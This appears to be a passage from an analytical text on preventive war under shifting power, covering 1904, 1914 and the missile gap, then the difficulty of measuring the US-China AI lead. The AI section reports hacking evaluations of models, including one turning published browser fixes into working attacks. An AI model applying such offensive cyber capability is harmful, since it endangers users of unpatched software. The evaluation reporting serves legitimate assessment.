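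Other historians dispute this reading. Bas and Coe acknowledge the dispute but do not try to settle it. More familiar accounts explain the war without a nuclear motive, stressing Egypt's expulsion of United Nations peacekeepers from the Sinai and its closing of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.

The case also does not fit the model well, because in the model the declining state, Egypt, has the motive for war, but Israel struck first. Bas and Coe's explanation therefore works only if Israel recognised Egypt's motive and acted before Egypt did. Such a pre-emptive attack could have happened even if Egypt had no intention of bombing Dimona, as long as Israel believed that it did. The claim that both governments could judge the effect of a bomb is also an assumption based on their circumstances, not on any Egyptian or Israeli estimate.

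### Learning during a war

In the usual models of private information, fighting helps end a war because the two sides learn more about their real strength from each battle, until they agree closely enough to settle. Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, analyse a model with both private information and a power shift, in which fighting can instead prolong the war. A state may learn from the fighting that its opponent will become too strong to tolerate, and so keep fighting.

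The 41% threshold helps to explain why. Suppose a border clash breaks out while the declining state puts the chance of a large shift at 30%, low enough that it would still accept a settlement. If its rival's new weapons then perform better than expected, the declining state's estimate may rise above 41%, and no settlement the rival can credibly offer will be good enough. Peace would then be harder to reach even though the two sides understand each other better. Powell's account of British leaders in 1939 is similar, except that they learned from Hitler's conduct before the war began.

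Wolford and his colleagues derive two further results that distinguish such wars from others. These wars can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last, and a state's war aims can grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be dangerous later. For example, a government that began by defending a province may end up trying to disarm its enemy permanently.

They warn anyone testing these theories against history that the patterns each simple theory predicts should appear only when the other problem is absent. So if a war drags on after both sides have learned a great deal, that is poor evidence that private information played no part in it.

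### How people respond to a rising rival

Every model in this section assumes that people think about shifting power in the way the theory requires. The political scientist Dustin Tingley tested this assumption experimentally in *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), using a bargaining game in which players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, but theory predicts that the prospect of more rounds makes bargaining in this game less efficient, because the rising player has more rounds in which to exploit its growing strength.

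Laboratory players tend to reject offers from an opponent whose bargaining strength is about to grow, even though rejection leaves both worse off. This effect disappears when the growth is small. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports such rejections in two further laboratory experiments. The researchers also measured participants' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, to study the role of emotion in these choices.

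In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley moved from abstract games to international politics. In the winter of 2013–14 he recruited 1,372 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They read about an island that the United States shared with another country. The other country wanted to take over a little of the American part and would later become either slightly or much more powerful. Some participants also read that both governments would publicly agree to the new division. Everyone then chose whether the United States should accept or reject the proposal, and explained why.

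Tingley's participants were most likely to reject the offer when the other country would become much more powerful and there was no public agreement, as the theory predicts. But a public agreement entirely removed the effect of the large shift. In the models, such an agreement has no effect because nobody can enforce it. Many participants seem to have expected countries to keep their word, or to have thought that they should.

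The written explanations were just as mixed. The most common theme was that the United States should use its advantage while it had one, which is the logic of preventive war. Others wrote about the deaths and expense a war would bring, or looked for alternatives such as diplomacy or selling the island. People who faced the larger shift wrote less about deaths and expense and more about acting before it was too late.

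In a second experiment, with 1,388 other people, the United States was the country that had grown stronger, and participants decided whether it should demand more of the island. They were much less aggressive than those in the first experiment, and most wanted no more land. Tingley had to tell them that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division, because without that line support for demanding more disappeared.

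The participants were ordinary adults making choices about an imaginary island, and leaders may think differently. Participants also knew how large the shift would be, so the experiments do not test how people handle doubt about its size. The results do suggest one way governments could misjudge each other. People expected a stronger rival to exploit its strength but mostly didn't want their own country to do the same. A rising state that sees no threat in its own growth may not understand why its rival is alarmed, and may offer inspections or limits too late.

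## Misjudged shifts: 1904, 1914 and the missile gap

Tingley told his participants how large the power shift would be, but governments have to estimate it from evidence such as railway construction, army budgets and missile tests. Japan did this reasonably well before it attacked Russia in 1904. Between 1957 and 1961, the United States forecast many times more Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union built, but it did not go to war. Germany's 1914 estimate of Russia's future strength is harder to judge, because the First World War began before Russia could finish rearming.

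### Japan and the Trans-Siberian Railway

In 1903 Japan and Russia were negotiating over Korea and Manchuria, the north-eastern part of China. Russia had occupied Manchuria in 1900 and agreed in 1902 to withdraw in stages, but stopped after the first. Japan wanted control of Korea and feared Russia would move there next.

Russia had a far larger army than Japan, but most of it was in Europe. Reinforcements would have to come by the Trans-Siberian Railway, which had a single track and a gap at Lake Baikal, where troops crossed by ferry or over the ice. Engineers were building a line around the lake, and Russia was also strengthening its Pacific squadron. Russia could not hide a railway on this scale, so Japan knew that power was shifting in Russia's favor but was less sure how fast.

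According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan’s Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, Japan assumed that Russia's Baltic fleet could not reach Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in Manchuria, before October 1904. Japan attacked the base by surprise in February, which left about eight months to deal with the ships there. The Baltic fleet did not arrive in the region until May 1905, after Port Arthur had surrendered, and Japan destroyed the fleet at the Battle of Tsushima.

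So Japan had fifteen months, not eight. If its government had known this, it might have waited a little longer, but the railway would still have been improving. The error could more easily have affected the month of the attack than the decision to attack.

The danger on land was real. Russia had roughly 100,000 soldiers east of Lake Baikal when the war began and around 300,000 at the Battle of Mukden a year later. These figures show what the railway could carry in an emergency, but Russia might not have sent as many soldiers in peacetime, so they are only a rough guide to the shift Japan would have faced if it had waited.

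Philip Streich and Jack Levy apply bargaining theory to this war in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*. Japan was unwilling to wait because of a commitment problem. Russia could have given up its claims in Korea in 1903 and revived them once it had a stronger army nearby, and it had just broken its promise on Manchuria.

But Japan negotiated for nearly six months and offered to accept Russia's special position in Manchuria if Russia accepted Japan's in Korea. A government convinced that no Russian promise would last had little reason to make this offer, except to gain time to prepare. If the offer was sincere, Russia could have had peace by accepting it. Private information helps explain why Russia refused. Its leaders underestimated both Japan's forces and its willingness to fight, so they saw little need to make concessions. Japan could have shown them its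 readiness only by giving up some of the surprise it was counting on.

The weight each explanation deserves depends on whether a Russian concession in Korea would have satisfied Japan. If it would have, Russia's misjudgment caused the war. If Japan would have attacked anyway before the railway improved, the misjudgment made little difference. Russia never made the concession, so the question remains open.

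### What Germany expected of Russia

Russia's defeat by Japan left it weak, and its recovery over the next decade alarmed Germany. Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) studied how governments judged Russian strength before the First World War. An extract in Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021) describes a sharp contrast between German leaders' views of Russia's present strength and their expectations of its future.

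Most German leaders had a low opinion of Russia as it was at the time. When Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, officials in Berlin thought that no rational Russian would risk war. In 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, reported that Russia was behind in reorganising and equipping its army. In October 1913 Kaiser Wilhelm II said that Russia would be no worry for the next six years. He was relying on gossip from an acquaintance from Russia's Baltic provinces, who had told him that the Tsar thought war impossible for six years.

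Russia's economy was growing, and it had adopted a four-year rearmament plan known as the Great Programme. In May 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany could then cope. He saw no alternative to a preventive war and urged Jagow to bring one about soon. Both Moltke and the Kaiser thought Russia was weak, but they disagreed about how long it would stay that way.

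Moltke's date was close to Russia's own. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, later said that even with French support Russia would have been clearly inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917, and perhaps until 1918. Wohlforth cites this remark from a memoir, so it is weaker evidence than a document from the time.

Nobody can check how strong Russia would have become, because the war interrupted the Great Programme almost as soon as it began. Russia's wartime record is poor evidence of this. Its armies invaded East Prussia in August 1914, sooner than German planners had expected, and then suffered a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg. Its government fell in 1917, but by then it had spent more than two years fighting a war it had not finished preparing for. A historian interviewed in 15 Minute History's *The Russian Empire on the Eve of World War 1* says more generally that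 only war really shows who has power.

A government is more likely to attack if it underestimates its rival's current strength and overestimates how strong the rival will become. In the running example, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, since war is worth 8 and the best peace 6.4. Suppose the chance is really 0.8 and will fall only to 0.6. War is then worth 7 and the best peace 7.3, so the state should not attack. Two errors of only 0.1 each are together enough to cause a war. The early Russian invasion of East Prussia suggests that Germany made the first error, but it is unknown whether it also made the second.

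Perceptions like these can differ widely from the statistics political scientists use. One standard index gave Russia 18% of world power before the war, but Wohlforth suggests that about 10% would fit contemporary opinion better, though he admits any such percentage is somewhat arbitrary. An analysis using index data found that the balance moved in favour of Russia and its allies between 1905 and 1910, whereas contemporaries thought it was most lopsided in 1905 and only starting to recover in 1910. *The Missing Link* tries to close this gap by converting capability data into scores that track how German leaders perceived power from 1871 to 1914, and comparing those scores with diplomatic documents.

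### Did fear of Russia cause the war?

Historians still disagree about Germany's responsibility for the war in 1914. Fritz Fischer made the best-known case for it, arguing that domestic instability and the belief that time was on Russia's side pushed Germany to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the subject, sets out three positions.

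Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia. Marc Trachtenberg agrees that Germany was thinking about prevention but finds similar thinking in Russia and France, and he stresses that Germany was reacting to Russian mobilisation. Copeland replies that Russia and France mobilised only because they thought war was days away. Stephen Schuker rejects the word "preventive". He argues that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its forces, and that a hypothetical danger at some indefinite date is not enough to make a war preventive.

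Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, thought German fears did not look unreasonable. The bargaining models partly support him, because a stronger Russia could have demanded more in the Balkans even without planning to attack anyone. Germany could therefore have had a preventive motive, but this does not show that the motive decided German policy.

Germany's low opinion of Russia could have made 1914 look like a good time to fight Russia, or it could have made Russia seem unlikely to fight, so that Austria-Hungary could punish Serbia at little risk. A German leader who called Russia unprepared may have had either in mind. Leaders who expected Russia to stay out would have misjudged it. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Russian ministers in July 1914 mainly wanted to keep their country a great power. Several predicted that war might bring down their own regime, but they still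 did not back away.

Moltke's advice alone does not explain the timing either, because he had given it before. During the Bosnian crisis he wrote that such a good opportunity for war was unlikely to return, and in 1912 he wanted war "the sooner the better". Germany stayed at peace both times. By 1914 the expected shift was nearer, which fits the model of a rising arrival rate. But the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand had also started a crisis, independently of German estimates of Russia.

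### Counting Soviet missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and a few weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans began to fear a "missile gap". The gap was a forecast of a power shift. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that it compared the missiles the United States planned to have with those it expected the Soviet Union to have.

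*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares the official forecasts with the launcher count that analysts later established.

| Middle of the year | Official estimate, February 1960 | Air Force estimate, February 1960 | Official estimate, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
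| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

The first forecast for 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The timing was also wrong, since the Soviet Union did not reach about the number expected for 1960 until mid-1962. The June 1961 estimate was badly wrong even about the number at the time. The Army and Navy dissented and correctly put it at "a few".

The analysts knew that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and wrongly assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 needed enormous support facilities and used extremely cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so the Soviet government decided to deploy only a few while it developed a more practical missile. The analysts did not know about this decision and based their forecasts on the output of one or two factories.

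Other evidence suggested that the programme was smaller. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 ICBM tests since the previous November, rather than the 20 to 30 the panel had expected. It concluded that this was not a crash programme, but that the Soviet Union might still have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. By April 1960 another group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that building a force of the expected size would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would probably have left some trace.

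The Air Force took the lack of evidence to mean that American intelligence was missing the sites. Its disagreement with the CIA was partly about how likely a search was to find the missiles if they existed. Suppose two analysts both initially think a large missile force is 60% likely. One thinks a search would find such a force 80% of the time, and the other only 20%. If the search finds nothing, the first analyst's estimate falls to 23% and the second's only to 55%. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, so American assumptions were part of the problem.

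### Why Khrushchev exaggerated

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the error worse. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented this as fact. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a tremendous programme when there was almost none. Penkovsky did expect the Soviet Union to have many missiles eventually.

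In the earlier models, a state that is arming has good reason to hide it, since discovery could bring an attack. Khrushchev had reason to do the opposite and claim missiles that he did not have, because enemies who believed him would think it was too late to attack safely. A state therefore gains by hiding a shift that is still to come and by exaggerating one that it can present as complete. Khrushchev's bluff went further than that of Saddam Hussein, who had only left room for doubt about his weapons.

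Khrushchev also hoped to gain concessions. He made the announcement during a crisis over Berlin, after giving the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms. The bluff did not get him the treaty. Parkinson and Potter write that the campaign faded against a united NATO response.

A boast about mass production is dangerous, however, because it also implies that many more missiles are coming. A rival that believes the boast may attack before they arrive or build more weapons of its own. The United States built more weapons. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) concludes that the supposed gap influenced the very close presidential election of 1960 and helped set patterns in the nuclear arms race that outlasted the Cold War. Khrushchev's claims were one cause of the scare, but CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) puts much of the blame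 on the impression made by real Soviet successes in missiles and space flight.

### How satellites ended the error

The bluff depended on Soviet secrecy. The United States had few well-placed spies in the Soviet Union (Bird 2013, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*), and its U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The flights ended when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Its planned route included two suspected missile sites.

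In August 1960 the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite returned its film. Its pictures were less sharp than those from the U-2 but covered far more ground. A flight in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two ICBM complexes.

As American coverage widened, the failure to find launchers gradually became stronger evidence that few existed. In June 1961 the official estimate still left open whether evidence was scarce because coverage was poor or because the Soviet Union had built few launchers. Further photographs, Penkovsky's reports and evidence that the Soviet Union was testing new missiles to replace the SS-6 made the second explanation much more convincing. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high, and said the number would not rise much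 in the coming months.

### Why no war followed

Many Americans had expected a dangerous power shift within a year or two, and in the simplest models such an expectation can be enough for war. But most analysts did not expect the shift to be decisive. An official estimate of February 1960 held that expense and technical uncertainty would prevent the Soviet Union from building a force that could attack without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Only the Air Force believed that the Soviet Union sought decisive superiority.

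This explanation is incomplete, because the forecasts later that year were more alarming. In August 1960 the projection the CIA favoured implied that by late 1961 Soviet missiles could damage most American bomber bases in a first salvo. Some in Washington evidently took such warnings seriously, although Defence Secretary Thomas Gates had told Congress in January that there was no missile gap.

The United States could also reduce the danger without fighting. Bas and Coe assume that a declining state cannot offset its rival's new weapon, but the United States was already building its own missiles. Some of them went to sea in late 1960 on Polaris submarines, which a surprise attack on bomber bases could not destroy. If the missile gap had been real, the American missiles would have made the shift much smaller.

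War would also have been terribly destructive, because the Soviet Union already had nuclear bombers and shorter-range missiles that could reach American allies in Europe. In the earlier illustration, a declining state with costs of 0.3 per period never attacks, however soon it expects the shift. President Eisenhower's official security policy had also rejected preventive war since the mid-1950s, although a president can abandon such a policy whenever he chooses.

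These explanations all predict the same outcome, so the case cannot show which mattered most. The error affected American politics and military spending, but there is little sign that it brought the country close to attacking.

### Cases known by their outcomes

Japan in 1904 and Germany in 1914 are standard examples of preventive war because wars broke out. Estimating how often an expected shift leads to war also requires counting the cases where governments expected a similar shift and stayed at peace, such as Germany in 1908–9 and 1912 and the United States before the Soviet atomic test of 1949. These cases are easy to overlook because historians have less reason to study wars that did not happen. The statistical tests of estimated shifts do include peaceful years.

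The records of leaders' motives are also incomplete. Moltke's plea for an early war comes from Jagow's account of their conversation, and the later dispute over war guilt gave all sides a reason to present their decisions favorably. Officials also have reason to give their colleagues and the public different arguments.

The three cases are enough to reject the idea that larger errors simply make war more likely. Japan attacked in 1904 with a fairly good estimate, while the United States stayed at peace even though its February 1960 forecast overestimated the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1961 by a factor of at least 35. Three cases are far too few to show how often a better estimate would have prevented a war.

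## What can and cannot be measured about a rival's AI

Satellites could end the missile gap because analysts could count launchers, which are large and stay in one place. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that artificial intelligence "escapes easy counting" and that available assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power.

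Most discussion focuses on the AI lead, which is how far one country's most capable AI systems are ahead of another's, usually stated in months. But a lead does not by itself shift power. For that to happen, researchers have to turn chips and electricity into a capable model, armed forces and companies have to put the model to use, and that use has to change who would win a war. An outsider can observe a good deal about a rival's chips and electricity but very little about how its use of AI would affect a war.

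### Chips and data centres

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. They use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment. Analysts can use this evidence to estimate how much computing a site could support.

A photograph does not show which chips are inside a data center, or whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It also does not show the computing power a company rents abroad, and smuggled chips may not appear in any trade record.

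Even an exact count of chips would be a poor measure of how far one country's AI is ahead of another's. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Similarly, American forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb failed partly because they did not allow for espionage.

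Other inputs are even more misleading. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several that people in Washington cite as signs that China is catching up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is of little use to a company that cannot get advanced chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian thinks such signs feed a fear that China has a secret advantage that tests of its models do not show.

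Qian wants to show that the United States can safely slow down, but a more suspicious reader could use the same argument against slowing down. If China is only six months behind with a sixteenth of the computing power, its shortage of chips is not a dependable limit on its progress either.

### Methods

A better training method can get more out of the same chips, and its description fits in a few files. The method is private information, since the developer knows it and has good reason to keep it from competitors.

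In practice, a great deal of knowledge about a country's AI reaches its rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists the ways Chinese laboratories benefit from being close behind. They read what American researchers publish, hear ideas that circulate socially in San Francisco, and copy efficiency gains that others have already proved. Spies may steal secrets, and laboratories can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

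ChinaTalk compares China's AI development to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without American work to follow. Nobody can check the second figure, because it describes a situation that has never existed. Even the Chinese laboratories may not know how well they would do alone.

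If the larger figure is roughly right, the measured lead depends partly on what the leader lets others see. American companies could widen it by waiting longer to release their models, even if Chinese research got no worse. A Chinese official who saw the lead grow could not easily tell whether American research had sped up or American companies had become more secretive.

### How far behind the released models are

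Outsiders can test released models directly. Some are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Others are closed, and users can reach them only through the developer's service.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into an index of general ability. The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and covers it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The main official American evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had a new name that included "super intelligence". Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) gave Chinese readers a broader estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*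 reports an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence.

| Source | When reported, 2026 | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models with best closed models, many subjects | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five subjects | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July | Two Chinese open models with closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Huxiu | September | Chinese with American AI in general | 3–12 months |
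| Mint | October | Best Chinese and American scores on one set of tests, LiveBench | 3% |
| 80,000 Hours | December | Chinese with American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Newspapers gave readers very different impressions of the gap between American and Chinese AI. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that the gap was the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months.

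Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Based on DeepSeek's published results, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI used different tests and found a gap of eight months. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% in one mathematics competition, which was too easy to separate them. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept secret, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%.

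Secret tests matter because a model may have seen the public ones in training, or its developer may have tuned it to do well on them. CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that GLM-5.2 could not have seen.

CAISI is not neutral, since its duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests for DeepSeek before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. Its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, although CAISI considered only two of its nine tests safely unseen by the model.

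The apparent size of the gap also depends on the unit of measurement. The 3% in the table is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4. CAISI's fitted scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two results cover different models at different dates, so they don't contradict each other, but a minister who saw only one would form a very different picture depending on which it was.

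The size of a lead in months depends on how it is measured. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older closed one. The best open model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

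A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so it can stay short just after the leader has jumped ahead. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another widely used index, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

### What hacking tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute ran two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate hacking tasks, and the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025,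 so open models seem to have been catching up.

The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from this result. It also does not treat the result as a forecast, because two American models had made unusually large advances in April and it was unclear whether open models would repeat them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure of six to seven months for hacking, from October. The methods differ, so the higher figure does not establish that the gap had grown again.

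Reactions to Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, show how quickly impressions change. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a test of designing web pages and similar software. On 23 July, a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind at hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about 20.

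Both reports could be accurate, since they concern different skills. The joint assessment was also preliminary, and it estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. An average can also mislead, because an attacker who can try many times may need only one success, and Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten. By September the model had fallen from third to ninth in a general ranking as new American models appeared, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

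### Open models are not a country

Many of the estimates compare open models with closed ones, which corresponds only roughly to comparing China with the United States. Most of the leading open models in 2026 were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American. But Alibaba, a Chinese company, offers some of its models only through its own service, and OpenAI and Google have both published open models.

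In the spring of 2026 the two gaps were probably about the same size. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.2 of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, so counting Alibaba's model would not have changed China's position. But companies' decisions about publishing their models could change the open-model gap without any change in China's capabilities. The gap would grow if Moonshot and its Chinese competitors stopped publishing their models, and it would vanish if an American company published its best model.

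CAISI avoids this problem by comparing the two countries' best released models. That still leaves out the models that neither country's laboratories have released.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. Its May list includes a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is marked as unreleased and has no score on the index.

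Epoch could list that system because its existence was public. A laboratory building a secret military system would have no reason to announce it. A laboratory that wanted to impress a rival could exaggerate its model's abilities, as Khrushchev exaggerated about his missiles, and outsiders could not test the claim without access to the model.

When laboratories hold models back, the real lead is much less certain than the published one. Suppose that released American models are six months ahead of released Chinese ones, and that laboratories in each country may have internal models zero to four months ahead of what they release. The real lead could then be anywhere between two and ten months. Each government may know how far ahead its own laboratories' internal models are, but it doesn't know the same about its rival's.

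Safeguards can hide a model's abilities even when the model is on sale. When UK AISI and CAISI compared American models with Kimi K3, they turned off the American models' safeguards against misuse. An ordinary customer, or a foreign government posing as one, would have met refusals and might have judged the models to be weaker at hacking than they were.

### What direct access does not settle

A laboratory knows more than outsiders about its own models, but even people with direct access to a model can disagree about what it can do. On one public set of programming problems, models tend to score lower in CAISI's tests than in other evaluators' tests. CAISI thinks this is probably because evaluators differ in the instructions they give the model, the software they run it with and how much text they let it read and write.

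UK AISI thinks its own tests probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not look for the settings that make them perform best. A rival that stole a model without the software its owner had built for it could underestimate the model in the same way.

A model's score also doesn't show why it failed. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep working through a long plan. A developer that saw only the same results would not know either, nor would it know how much work remained before its model could finish the attack.

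### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A six-month lead matters more if the leader can use its AI to build better AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of systems helps build a better one. They think the early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI that writes code. They also cite sceptics, who argue that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

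Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These answers are forecasts and do not measure whether any laboratory is working faster now. A laboratory could also become much faster at routine work while its AI remained poor at judging what is worth trying.

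AI's effect on a lead depends on whose progress it speeds up. Suppose that two countries each gain one unit of ability a month and that the leader is six units ahead. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the lead grows to 12 units after six months. If it doubles the pace of both, the lead stays at six units, but the follower needs three months instead of six to reach the leader's current level, so the lead measured in time has halved.

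A laboratory has private information about how much AI is speeding up its work today, even if it measures the speedup imperfectly, and it could let inspectors see its records. But neither the laboratory nor its rivals know whether those gains will compound over the next few years, so it has nothing to show inspectors about that.

### From ability to military power

Far less information is public about the military use of AI models than about their test scores. According to Huxiu's account of the American think tank's report, leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses have kept armed forces from deploying them widely. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has an annex on links between Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and the Chinese military's cyber force. It also has a classified annex, so some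 of the evidence is available to the US government but not to the public.

Governments have difficulty observing how AI is used even in their own economies. The same committee found that Chinese open models are already widely used in the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. Once people have downloaded an open model, they can run it on a private computer without the developer or any government knowing.

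Test scores are an imperfect guide to performance in war. The simulated company network had no active defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended military network. But a model does not have to be the best in the world to be dangerous, so for some purposes a country's level of capability matters more than how far it trails its rival. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the leaders at hacking, had attacked six releases of the Firefox browser. It turned security fixes that the developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

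Cyberattacks can also hide part of the present balance of power. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to do well. The attacker could not correct the mistake by revealing the break-in, because the victim would then repair the damage. China faced the same problem with its hidden army in Korea in 1950.

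The largest military question is whether AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers can strike back after almost any attack. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could find and destroy those weapons, or make missile defences good enough to stop any that survived. Fearon, whose account of bargaining and war underlies the earlier models, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal any decisive advance before its owner gains much from it. Nobody has built such systems, so this is another uncertainty that both rivals share.

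In the earlier example with two possible sizes of shift, the declining state preferred war once it put the chance of a large shift above 41%. Suppose that a large shift will happen only if AI gains compound and the resulting systems prove decisive in war. An official who gives the first a 70% chance, and the second a 70% chance if the first happens, puts the chance of a large shift at 49%. A colleague who says 50% for each gets 25%. Differences in these judgments can therefore put two officials on opposite sides of the threshold, even if they agree on every test score and on the exact length of the lead.

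Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none had a clear answer. Qian believes the answer depends less on benchmarks than on how threatening people think China is.

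## How a misjudged AI lead could lead to war

American and Chinese companies announce new AI models and sell access to them, so neither government has to guess whether the other country is pursuing advanced AI. By contrast, nobody outside Iraq was sure that its weapons programmes existed. The United States and China can still hide how capable their unreleased models are, and neither knows how much future models would change a war.

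Participants in an exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, by the American policy research institute RAND, debated how the United States would suffer if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. They worried about not knowing whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly.

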